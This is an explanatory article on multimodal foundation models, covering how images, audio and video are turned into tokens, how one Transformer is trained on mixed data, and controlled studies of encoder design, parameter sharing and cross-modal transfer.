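# Multimodal foundation models and the case for them as a route to AGI

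## What a multimodal model is and how images and sound become tokens

A multimodal foundation model is one large neural network that takes in more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text, images, sound or video. Some of these networks also produce more than one kind, and a few output movements for a robot. They are called foundation models because developers train them once, at great expense, on a very large and general collection of data, and then adapt them to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on multimodal models, at least in the weak sense that they accept pictures as well as words.

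Some AI companies consider multimodal models the most likely route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Others focus mostly on text and computer code and treat images as a useful extra. Judging that disagreement requires some knowledge of how images and sound are converted into input for the network, because the conversion discards much of the information in them.

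### The network underneath

Nearly all of these models are Transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A Transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the network represents each one as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with two main parts.

For each token, the attention part computes how relevant every other token is, then adds a weighted blend of their information to that token's vector. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "trophy". The feed-forward part processes each token separately. In a standard Transformer, the feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up what the network has learned. Attention in its basic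 form compares every token with every other, so a sequence twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. For text the task is next-token prediction. The network receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They often track progress with perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not met before. If the model gave the true tokens of a passage the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, its perplexity on that passage is

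$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or solve long problems. Developers therefore train it further, in part with reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics problems with known answers suit this method well because a program can score the attempts.

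Multimodal models rely on the fact that a Transformer can use the same blocks to process anything that can be turned into a sequence of vectors, whether or not those vectors represent words.

### Three designs

The cheapest way to build a multimodal model is to start from a finished language model. Engineers attach an encoder, a separate network that turns an image or a sound into vectors, and then train the language model for a comparatively short time to use those vectors alongside its word tokens. Nearly all of the language model's learning therefore happens before it receives any images. PaliGemma, for example, combines the image encoder SigLIP with the language model Gemma, according to Google Cloud's *Google models*, a catalogue of the company's systems. Researchers call this approach late fusion because the image goes through its own network before it joins the text.

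In joint training, developers pretrain one network on text, images and perhaps sound from the start, or nearly so. Google calls its Gemini models "natively multimodal", and its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* presents that model as a new one rather than an adaptation of a predecessor. A jointly trained network may still have an encoder in front of it. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, trained a Transformer from scratch on text and images together, but in their default setup every image first went through an encoder whose parameters they kept frozen. Early fusion is stricter, because lightly processed tokens of every modality enter one network at its first layer. Joint training therefore describes when in training the modalities are combined, while early fusion describes where in the network, and a system can have one without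 the other.

A unified model both understands and generates more than one modality. Many chat assistants only appear to do this. When a user asks for a drawing, the language model writes a description and passes it to a separate image generator, which receives nothing else from the conversation. In a unified model, the same network that processed the conversation also makes the picture. This design overlaps with the others, because developers can train a unified model from scratch or start from a finished language model. Tong and colleagues point out that most current work starts from a finished language model, which makes it hard to separate what the multimodal training contributed from what the language model already had.

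### From CLIP to Chameleon

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training moved each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. CLIP could then rank captions by how well they fitted a picture, though it could not write sentences. Later systems reused its image encoder to turn pictures into vectors related to language.

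DeepMind's Flamingo, of April 2022, joined an image encoder to a large language model. The researchers kept both frozen and trained new layers between them, including a small network that reduced each image or clip to 64 vectors. Flamingo could answer questions about a picture when given a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI announced image input for GPT-4 in March 2023 and released it to ChatGPT's mass audience that September, without disclosing how the model worked.

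Gemini 1.0 followed in December 2023, and Google presented it as multimodal from the ground up. The Gemini paper, which HackerNoon reprints, describes a Transformer that accepts text interleaved with sound, photographs, charts, PDFs and video, and can produce both images and text. Its image encoding drew on Flamingo, so it departed less from the earlier design than Google's marketing suggested.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, shows what a single network can gain over a chain of them. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode used one model to transcribe the user's speech, GPT-4 to write a reply, and a third model to read the reply aloud. The transcription lost tone of voice, laughter and background noise, and replies took 5.4 seconds on average with GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as one network on text, images and sound, which cut the average to about a third of a second and let the model respond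 to how something was said.

In the same month, Meta's researchers published Chameleon, the simplest early-fusion design of the group. Chameleon converts each image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, as it does with text, and a single Transformer predicts both kinds of token in whatever order they occur. When Meta released the model to other researchers, it withheld image generation.

### What the leading models of late 2026 accept and produce

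Most of the strongest models of 2026 take in images and output text, according to the labs' documentation, although this history might lead one to expect unified models.

OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as the model's inputs and text as its only output. It marks audio and video as unsupported and lists image generation as a tool the model can call. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has the same inputs and output, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList. Anthropic's *Models overview* likewise lists text and image input and text output for every current Claude model, including Claude Fable 5.2.

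Google's models accept more kinds of input. Gemini 3 Pro takes text, images, audio and video, and answers in text. So does Gemini Robotics ER 2, a July 2026 model that reasons about physical scenes (Google DeepMind, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), but its inputs are less clear. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, lists text and images as inputs and text as output (*Gemini 4 Argon (high)*). *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes the model rebuilding scenes in simulation from robot camera feeds and people's first-person video. Both descriptions may be right, because video can enter a model as a series of still images.

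Google has other models for other kinds of output. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of technical summaries, lists Gemini 4 Argon, an image model called Nano Banana 2.1, a family of speech models and the video model Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash among its entries for autumn 2026. The Omni line comes closest to a unified product. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* gives its slogan as "Create anything from anything", but says that it starts with video. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the first version accepted text, images, audio and video and returned video with sound. The company also found that the model could change what people say in a video, and held that function back. The November update, introduced in Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), makes and edits 15-second clips.

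A fully unified model exists at a smaller scale. *Rho-1* (2026), a research preview from the AI company Reka dated 5 October, describes a network of 19 billion parameters, trained from scratch, that takes in and generates text, images and video and also outputs robot actions. Two streams, one for understanding and one for generation, share the same attention. At the top of the network, one output component predicts the next text token, while another builds pictures by removing noise in eight passes. In Reka's demonstration, a user asks for a picture of a lighthouse, has the model put a box around it, turns the picture into a drone shot, adds a snowstorm to the video and asks what changed. The model does all of this in one session without calling another model. The demonstration shows that the design works, but it is little evidence of how well, because Reka chose it. In its reasoning before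 the last answer, the model wrote that the first video was sunny "with falling snow", although that video was not supposed to contain snow.

### How a picture becomes tokens

Text needs little preparation. A tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries, and the network looks up a vector for each piece. The tokenizer can also turn the tokens back into exactly the original text. Pictures have no ready-made pieces, and every way of dividing them into tokens has drawbacks.

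The simplest method cuts the picture into square patches, as Google's Vision Transformer did in 2020. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, becomes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers, and a learned multiplication turns those into a vector of the width the Transformer uses. This step need not lose any information, but shrinking the image to 224 by 224 pixels beforehand does. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as the shrunken copy, in which a page of print becomes unreadable. With raw patches, the Transformer must also learn to detect edges, textures and objects itself.

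Most systems therefore compress the picture first. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and one that rebuilds the image from it. Developers train the two together so that the rebuilt image resembles the original. The VAE in the image generator Stable Diffusion would store our 224-pixel image as a grid of 28 by 28 cells with four numbers in each, or 3,136 numbers instead of 150,528. These codes are continuous, meaning that each number can take any value. They keep colour and layout well but lose fine texture and small lettering, which the rebuilding network replaces with plausible detail. The training also does not push images with similar meanings towards similar codes.

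A learned codebook makes the codes discrete. Training produces a fixed list of vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each cell of the compressed image with the number of the nearest entry on the list. Chameleon turned a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 such numbers from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each number takes 13 bits, so the whole image fits in about 1.7 kilobytes, against 786 kilobytes for the raw pixels. The network can then process images the way it processes text, and generate them by predicting the next token. With continuous codes, the model has no finite list to choose from, and it usually generates images by diffusion, the gradual removal of noise. Rounding to the nearest entry loses detail, however. The Chameleon paper acknowledges that its tokenizer rebuilt images with a lot of text poorly, which limited how well the model could read documents.

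Semantic encoders descend from CLIP. SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, learned mainly by matching images to their captions, with extra training tasks to preserve local detail. It turns our 224-pixel image into 256 vectors of 1,152 numbers each, nearly twice as many numbers as the pixels contained. It drops some details because of how it was trained, not for lack of room. Training rewards keeping what captions mention, such as objects, scenes and actions, more than it rewards keeping the exact shade of a wall or the number of slats in a fence.

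For this reason many researchers assumed that a semantic encoder would work for understanding images but that generating them required a VAE. Several unified models use both. Tong and colleagues tested the assumption by training the same network, with 1.5 billion parameters active for each token, on different visual inputs: two VAEs, several semantic encoders and raw 14-pixel patches. SigLIP 2, a semantic encoder, beat the VAEs at answering questions about images, as expected, but also at generating images. Raw patches came fairly close on the questions but did worse on generation. The choice of input hardly affected perplexity on text.

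That is good evidence against the need for two encoders, but it leaves open how much detail is lost in encoding. The generation benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, measure whether a new picture fits its written prompt. They don't test whether the model can reproduce a particular photograph, so an encoder could drop the slats in the fence without lowering the score. A separately trained decoder also produced the final pixels. Checking whether a model can edit a family photograph without altering the faces would require a different test.

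Developers can also choose how many tokens to use for an image. Google's Gemma 3 takes images of 896 by 896 pixels and encodes each as 256 tokens, according to the copy of its model card that AlphaNeural hosts. Dividing an image that size into 14-pixel-square patches would give 4,096 patches, which Gemma 3 averages in groups of sixteen to produce the 256 tokens. Its successor, Gemma 4, lets users choose from settings between 70 and 1,120 tokens per image. NVIDIA, which offers the model on its own platform, recommends the low settings for captions and video and the high ones for documents and small print. A wrong answer about a receipt may therefore come from a low setting that blurred the digits before the language model received the image.

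### Sound

A microphone signal is a long list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 or 24,000 a second, which is far too many to make each one a token. For understanding speech, engineers usually convert the signal into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and run an encoder over it much as they would with an image. The usual kind of spectrogram discards phase, the precise alignment of the waves. Phase matters little for recognising words, but a system must estimate it to produce sound from a spectrogram.

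For generating speech or music, developers more often use a neural audio codec, which works like an image codebook with several layers. The first code gives a rough version of a slice of sound, and each later code corrects the error left by the ones before it. Meta's EnCodec, released in 2022, cuts sound into 75 slices a second. In one common setting it uses eight codes per slice, or 6,000 bits a second, which is a sixty-fourth of the uncompressed recording's bit rate. Mimi, which the French laboratory Kyutai built for its speech model Moshi in 2024, also uses eight codes per slice but only 12.5 slices a second. As the number of codes falls, the timbre of a voice, the echo of a room and the background sounds degrade before the words do. A written transcript is the extreme case, keeping the words but losing the speaker, the tone, the hesitations and every sound that is not speech.

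### An hour of video against an hour of talk

Video multiplies all these counts. Tong and colleagues took one frame from each second of video and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels. At 256 tokens per frame, an hour of video takes 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 tokens. If someone talks throughout that hour at 150 words a minute, an ordinary conversational pace, the transcript has 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens at the usual rate of about four tokens to three English words. The frames take about 77 times as many tokens as the transcript and, under basic attention, about 5,900 times as many comparisons, though developers have shortcuts that reduce this.

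The ratio depends heavily on the encoding:

| One hour of | Encoding | Tokens or codes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Transcript at 150 words a minute | about 12,000 |
| Speech | Mimi, 12.5 slices a second, 8 codes each | 360,000 |
| Speech | EnCodec, 75 slices a second, 8 codes each | 2,160,000 |
| Video, one frame a second | 70 tokens a frame (lowest Gemma 4 setting) | 252,000 |
| Video, one frame a second | 256 tokens a frame | 921,600 |
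| Video, one frame a second | 1,120 tokens a frame (highest Gemma 4 setting) | 4,032,000 |

The codec rows slightly overstate the processing load. In Moshi, for example, a small secondary network handles the eight codes in each slice, so the main network takes only 45,000 steps per hour of audio.

These counts measure how much a network has to process, not how much it can learn. In an hour of someone lecturing at a desk, most frames nearly repeat the one before. Sampling one frame a second also discards much of what makes video different from photographs. It drops 29 of every 30 frames from a camera that records 30 frames a second, and can entirely miss a handclap, a dropped glass or the direction of a quick gesture. Sampling ten frames a second would catch more of these events, but it would bring the hour to 9.2 million tokens, about nine times the million tokens that fit in Gemini 3 Pro's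 context window, the most the model can process at once. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 accepts up to 60 seconds of video at one frame a second, or 4,200 tokens at its lowest setting and 67,200 at its highest.

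## How one network is trained on several kinds of data

Training one Transformer on both text and images requires a measure of error for each. Next-token prediction provides one for text, but it cannot be applied directly to continuous image codes because there is no finite list of possible codes to predict from.

Tong and colleagues trained one network to predict the next token in text and, at the same time, to remove noise from images. *Transfusion* (2024) introduced this method.

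### One training step

In the default setup, each training step processes about two million tokens, arranged as 512 sequences of 4,096. Some sequences hold web text, and others hold captioned photographs or video frames. A few hold images from a moving robot's camera, with the robot's movements written out as text. In one long run, the mixture was 50% text, 25% video, 22.5% captioned images and 2.5% robot data.

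Suppose one sequence contains the caption "a red bicycle against a brick wall", followed by the photograph. The network looks up a vector for each caption token. The frozen encoder SigLIP 2 turns the photograph into 256 vectors, and a learned multiplication converts them to the width of the Transformer. Special tokens mark where the image begins and ends. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, developers usually freeze image and sound tokenizers at this stage because these components define the space in which the main network works, and changing them midway would invalidate what it had already learned.

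For the caption, the error is the next-token cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}=-\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the network gave to the true token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it. A token that received a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that received 0.01 adds 4.6.

For the photograph, the error comes from flow matching, a variant of diffusion in which the path from noise to picture is a straight line. Call the 256 clean vectors $z_0$. The training program draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

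$$z_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,z_0.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the clean image. The network receives $z_t$ in place of the photograph and has to predict the velocity, meaning the direction and speed of travel from the noise to the image, which is $z_0-\epsilon$. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t,t,\text{context})-(z_0-\epsilon)\rVert^2\right].$$

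If one number in the image code has a clean value of 2, the noise is −1 and $t$ is 0.25, the network receives 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25. The correct velocity is 2 − (−1) = 3, so a prediction of 2.6 gives a squared error of 0.16. The network isn't given the noise that the program drew, so it usually cannot predict the velocity exactly. It learns to predict the average velocity over all the images that could have produced the noisy input, and the caption narrows those images down to red bicycles.

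The program then adds the two losses, with a weight of 1.0 for text and 3.0 for images:

$$\mathcal{L}=1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+3.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}.$$

One loss measures log-probabilities and the other squared distances, so there is no natural way to convert between them. The researchers therefore chose loss weights that kept training stable. They also tried adjusting the weights at every step to keep the two losses in balance. This raised the network's score on the image benchmark DPG-Bench from 0.570 to 0.612, but text perplexity worsened from 15.06 to 15.36.

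Finally, one backward pass computes how each parameter affected the total, and the program adjusts them all. A parameter used for both text and images receives the combined adjustment. If the text and image adjustments point in opposite directions, they offset each other.

### Which tokens can use which

During training, a mask limits which tokens attention can draw on. For text the mask is causal, meaning each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Otherwise the network could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

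Within an image, attention runs both ways, so all 256 tokens can use one another. This doesn't reveal the clean image, because every image token carries noise and the clean version never enters the network. Two-way attention also suits images because their patches have no natural order, and the bricks on the left of the wall have to line up with those on the right. In a video, the tokens of each frame can use that whole frame and all earlier frames, but no later ones.

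The order of caption and picture determines what the network learns from a pair. If the caption comes first, the image tokens can use it, and the network learns to generate a picture from a description. Putting the picture first teaches the network to write the description instead. This is harder when the picture is noised, because the caption's tokens attend to the noised version, which is mostly noise when $t$ is small.

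The trained model switches between generating text and generating images. It produces text one token at a time until it outputs the marker that opens an image. The program then appends 256 vectors of pure noise, and the model moves them along its predicted velocities in 25 steps. The model then closes the image and returns to text, while a separate decoder turns the finished vectors into pixels.

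### Predicting image tokens from a list

Chameleon represents images as tokens from a codebook, so it can use the same cross-entropy loss and causal mask for text and images. Engineers can therefore reuse language-model software almost unchanged. But rounding images to codebook entries loses detail, and the model generates a picture's 1,024 tokens one at a time, with no way to revise earlier ones.

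*Transfusion* compares its mixed objective with Chameleon's image tokens at matched model sizes and amounts of data. The mixed objective did better even on text-only benchmarks, which is surprising because both methods treat text the same way. Both did somewhat worse on text than a text-only recipe. Chameleon's loss came from both the image tokens and the architectural changes that keep its training stable. The paper offers two possible explanations for the gap between the two methods, but the experiment does not distinguish between them. Text and image tokens may compete for probability in Chameleon's shared output list, or diffusion may need fewer parameters for images and leave more for text.

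### Which parameters to share

Designers can share the attention and feed-forward layers between modalities or give each modality its own copy. Separate feed-forward layers take up more memory but need no more computation per token, because each token goes through only the copy for its modality. In the network that Tong and colleagues trained, separating these layers raised the total from 1.5 to 2.3 billion parameters, of which each token still used 1.5 billion. Perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and the DPG-Bench score rose from 0.45 to 0.47.

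A second group led from Meta took the block apart more systematically in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), published in August. They trained networks on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, and compared each with a network trained on only one of the two. Negative numbers mean that the second modality helped:

| Design | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
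|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Separate feed-forward layers, shared attention | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Separate feed-forward layers and separate attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Everything separate | about 0 | about 0 |

Full sharing hurt both modalities, while shared attention with separate feed-forward layers helped both. The researchers suggest that attention lets the model use information from one modality when processing the other, and that feed-forward layers need capacity specific to each. The third row is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the version with separate attention also stopped text tokens from attending to image tokens. The result therefore does not show whether separate attention weights would hurt performance if the tokens could still interact.

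The team also kept the data trivial so that differences between the designs would be easy to detect. The images were squares of a single colour, and each word in the text was one repeated letter. When the team paired web text with real photographs instead, perplexity was 0.075 worse than with text alone, even with separate feed-forward layers. All runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much these small differences would vary from run to run. The ranking of the designs is still believable, because separate feed-forward layers also did better in the March experiment on real data. The size of the benefit could be different in a commercial model.

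The benefit does not depend on diffusion. The August team repeated the test of the second design with raw pixels, with a CLIP-type encoder paired with a VAE, and with discrete image tokens. In every case, each modality helped the other.

### Letting the network divide itself

If text and images each have their own copy of the feed-forward layer, both get the same capacity, even if one needs more. A mixture of experts lets the model learn how to divide capacity during training. It replaces the feed-forward layer with many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Tong and colleagues settled on 256 experts per layer, with 16 active for each token. Their standard mixture-of-experts model has 13.5 billion parameters but uses only about 1.5 billion for each token.

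They then added their preferred design choices one at a time, with the same data and the same amount of computation throughout:

| Design | Text perplexity | DPG-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feed-forward layers, VAE image codes | 15.93 | 0.45 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | 15.13 | 0.47 |
| SigLIP 2 in place of the VAE | 15.06 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of experts | 12.49 | 0.63 |

Finally, predicting the clean image instead of the velocity brought the image score to 0.65. The mixture of experts also beat a design that keeps separate attention weights for each modality.

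The large drop in perplexity in the bottom row is weak evidence about multimodal training in particular, because a mixture of experts has far more parameters to store knowledge in and helps text-only models too. In the same study's scaling experiments, a text-only network's perplexity fell from 13.6 to 12.0 when it became a mixture of experts, at equal computation. The row does show that the technique still works when half of the data is visual. Increasing the number of experts from 32 to 1,008, with 16 active throughout, kept improving results on both text and images.

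The experts also specialised by modality. One expert was reserved for each modality in advance, but nothing else in the training made the router sort tokens by type, and one term in the loss pushed it to use all experts evenly. The researchers counted an expert as a text expert if the router chose it more than three times as often for text tokens as for image tokens, and as a vision expert in the opposite case. Most experts became text experts. They dominated the early layers, while vision and mixed experts became more common later. Vision experts may be nearly absent from the early layers because the encoder has already done the early visual processing.

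The router sent image tokens to nearly the same experts whether the model was describing a picture or generating one, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. Reka's Rho-1, by contrast, uses separate streams for understanding and generation. The routing data suggests that this separation is unnecessary but does not show which design generates better images.

### Does a separate image encoder help?

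Most experiments with each of these designs used an encoder. Early fusion removes the encoder and feeds image patches to the main network after a single multiplication. The most extensive comparison is *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), by Shukor, Fini and colleagues at Apple and Sorbonne University. They trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters active per token, on captioned images, web pages that mix text with pictures, and plain text. The models took in images but produced only text. The encoders in the late-fusion models were also trained from scratch, so neither design benefited from earlier training.

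The two performed about equally. The researchers fitted the loss $L$ on held-out data to a standard formula,

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

in which $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss that no amount of either would remove. For both designs, the best achievable loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.049, so ten times the computation cut it by about 11%. Early fusion had a slight lead in small models, which shrank as the models grew. After a short round of training on questions about images, models of about 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6 with early fusion and 46.8 with late fusion on a set of visual question benchmarks.

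Late fusion needed more parameters to reach the same result. The team paired early-fusion models of 1.63 billion and 3.35 billion parameters with late-fusion models of 1.75 billion and 3.7 billion, which are 7% and 10% larger. A late-fusion model can have more parameters for the same computation because its encoder processes only image tokens. Late fusion also took more memory and longer to train, and the best late-fusion model for a given compute budget became relatively larger as the budget grew. The extra parameters add to a company's continuing costs when it serves a model to millions of users.

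Mixtures of experts also helped. With eight experts and one active per token, early-fusion models beat ordinary ones that took the same compute to run, though the lead narrowed as the models grew. A learned router did better than a fixed rule that sent text to text experts and images to image experts. The experts specialised more in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study also from Meta and New York University, disputes the tie. The researchers trained every component from scratch and counted the computation used in every stage. With a main network of 1.7 billion parameters, the version with an encoder averaged 44.4% on visual questions, against 39.0% for the version without one. The gap was widest for reading text and charts, at 38.2% against 25.2%. Across five sizes, up to 6.4 billion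 parameters, models without an encoder needed about three times the computation to match those with one. Text scores were comparable.

Brown and colleagues trace the disagreement to two choices in the Apple study. Apple may have set the encoder's learning rate, the size of each adjustment, too low, and its formula averaged the losses on text, web pages and captions, which can hide a visual weakness. The first objection is stronger because averaging cannot explain why early fusion also did slightly better on Apple's visual questions. A badly trained encoder could explain both results. When Apple tuned the rate for encoders trained from scratch, it reported only values between a tenth and a thousandth of the main network's rate.

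The new study also offers a way to reconcile the two positions. The team removed the encoder and put the same 0.4 billion parameters inside the main network, as extra feed-forward layers that only image tokens use. Placing them in the first eight layers restored the score to 45.0%. Placing them in the last eight did not help (35.1%), and neither did making the whole network bigger for all tokens. Early fusion therefore lacked parameters reserved for images near the start of the network, and a separate encoder is only one way to provide them. This agrees with the finding that text and images need their own feed-forward layers. But the result may depend on how images enter the network. A more elaborate way of embedding patches matched the encoder when it compressed larger images into the same 256 tokens.

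Developers have not settled the matter either. Brown and colleagues note that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained Kimi K3's encoder from scratch together with the language model. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling as "encoder-free", then gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, an encoder with 292 million parameters.

### Why many developers start from a finished language model

Most of these experiments trained the whole model from scratch, but most developers add images to a finished language model, which is cheaper. Shukor and colleagues compared early-fusion models trained from scratch with models built on a language model that had already processed more than two trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but they could need as many as a trillion to catch up on plain text and on web pages with pictures.

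The Apple team concludes that training from scratch may be cheaper overall, because training the language model on two trillion tokens also costs money. That is right for a lab starting with nothing, but one that trains language models anyway has already paid for those tokens, so by the same numbers, starting from the finished model is cheaper.

Pretrained encoders add to the advantage over early fusion. When Apple's researchers started from both a pretrained language model and a pretrained CLIP encoder, the gap was hardest for early fusion to close on captions. Freezing the encoder gave the best results, with 54.1% on visual questions, compared with 43.5% when the encoder learned at the same rate as the rest of the model. Freezing is also simple, since engineers can train a thin connecting layer and leave the large components unchanged. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* says that this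 limits how well the modalities can work together, because a frozen encoder cannot adapt to the language model.

Brown and colleagues found some evidence for that cap, although it comes from an encoder that they did not freeze. They added images to a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that they had trained on a trillion tokens. A new encoder trained along with the language model beat a pretrained one on visual questions, mostly those about printed text, charts and spatial detail, even though the comparison did not count the pretrained encoder's earlier training. The researchers suspect that CLIP-style training had discarded fine detail, which the language model then had to recover.

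Adding images late also caused little or no loss of language skill in their experiment, although such a loss is the most common worry about the method. They kept 70% of the additional training as plain text, and every version stayed within one point of a text-only model on language benchmarks. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, found that language performance collapsed when the additional training used only captions, whereas mixing images in from the start protected it.

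## What the kinds of data do to one another during training

When one network trains on text and images together, each kind of data can change how well the network learns the other. Researchers call this effect transfer when learning improves, and modality competition when learning gets worse because one kind of data uses up capacity that the other needed. Many developers hope that training on images will make a model reason better in words. If images neither help nor hurt the text, joint training still produces a model that can also handle pictures, but it reasons about text no better than a model trained on text alone.

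Comparing released models does not show how the kinds of data affect one another, because the models also differ in other ways. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in early 2026, scored 31.5% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge. Its text-only predecessor, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 23.9%. But *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report, shows that the new model also trained on about 15 trillion additional tokens, with more weight on code. The extra training or the added code could have raised the score. Controlled experiments change one factor at a time, but researchers can usually afford them only with much smaller models.

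### Text helps with images more than images help with text

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the August 2026 study led from Meta, reports the most systematic of these experiments. The team compared three kinds of training: predicting web text, writing captions for photographs (understanding) and producing photographs (generation). They kept one kind fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of another. To measure understanding, they briefly fine-tuned each network on questions about images and tested it on 16 benchmarks.

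| Training added | Effect on text | Effect on understanding | Effect on generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| Understanding | Slight loss | – | Clear gain |
| Generation | No clear change | No clear change | – |

Unsurprisingly, a network needs language to answer a question about a picture or generate one from a written prompt. But adding text to the training data also reduced the error when the network generated images with no caption. The researchers connect this to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that text and images reflect the same underlying world, so learning the structure of one prepares a network for the other.

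Another of their results makes that explanation doubtful. The meaningless text of repeated letters that they used to compare designs lowered the image error more than real text did, even though it contains no knowledge of the world. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from something more general about how the shared layers learn.

The gap between understanding and generation is easier to interpret. Both tasks used the same set of about 350 million captioned photographs, so the gap comes from the tasks.

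The team also varied the mixture while keeping the total at one trillion tokens. The network trained on 10% text and 90% image data averaged 32.7 on the visual questions, while the one trained on 70% text averaged 38.1 with only a third as much image data. Each mixture had one run, so small differences mean little, such as the changes from 36.1 to 35.0 to 36.8 as the text share rose from 20% to 30% to 40%.

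The best mixture was 70% text, 25% understanding and 5% generation. The researchers then compared it with a mixture of 50%, 25% and 25%, using a mixture-of-experts network with 13.5 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens. The text-heavy mixture raised accuracy on language benchmarks from 52.9% to 54.3% and the visual average from 41.4 to 43.1. Generated pictures also matched their prompts slightly better, with a GenEval score of 0.482 against 0.467, despite a fifth as much generation training. But the error in predicting the images themselves rose from 0.261 to 0.272. This fits Tong and colleagues' explanation for their own similar results, that text helps generation largely by helping the network understand the prompt.

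Tong and colleagues also compared general data with data from the task itself. They trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images, and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of plain text, captioned images or video. All the mixed versions did better on visual questions, including the one whose extra data was video without words. Repetition may have held back the specialised network. Question-answering collections are small, and if the team used the set of about seven million examples that it used for fine-tuning, the network would have seen the same questions many times over 100 billion tokens. The result is still useful to developers, because general data is much easier to collect than good questions.

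### What carries over from recognising to drawing

Photographs contain too many things to show exactly what transfers, so the August team built a second test from CLEVR, a program that renders scenes of simple objects such as cubes and spheres. The program records the colour, shape, size and position of every object, which let the researchers remove a concept from one kind of training and leave it in the other. For example, a network might answer questions about yellow objects during training but never have to draw one. The team then asked it to draw a yellow object and compared the result with those of two other networks, one trained on yellow objects in both tasks and one trained on them in neither.

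Colour and shape did not transfer between understanding and generation in either direction. A network that had learned about yellow only by answering questions drew yellow objects no better than one that had not been trained on the colour at all. Spatial relations, size and the number of objects transferred at least partly from understanding to generation. In the opposite direction, only counting benefited, and only slightly.

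A plausible reason is that drawing one object behind another only requires rearranging things the network can already draw, while a new colour requires pixel values it has never had to produce.

In a follow-up, the team trained the networks for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing colours and shapes. Networks that had already learned to draw a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it faster than networks that had never been trained on it. Averaged over the retraining, their accuracy was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Learning to answer questions first gave almost no head start in drawing colours, and only a small one in drawing shapes. Generation therefore teaches the network something useful for understanding, but the network needs further training before it can use what it learned. This could matter for tasks that depend on fine visual detail, which standard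 benchmarks mostly do not test. However, the scenes were very simple, and each score rested on about 100 prompts or questions per concept, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### When images cost the text something

In the August team's comparison of designs, single-colour images improved text perplexity by 0.211 and random visual noise improved it by 0.183. Natural photographs worsened it by 0.075, and video worsened it by 0.052.

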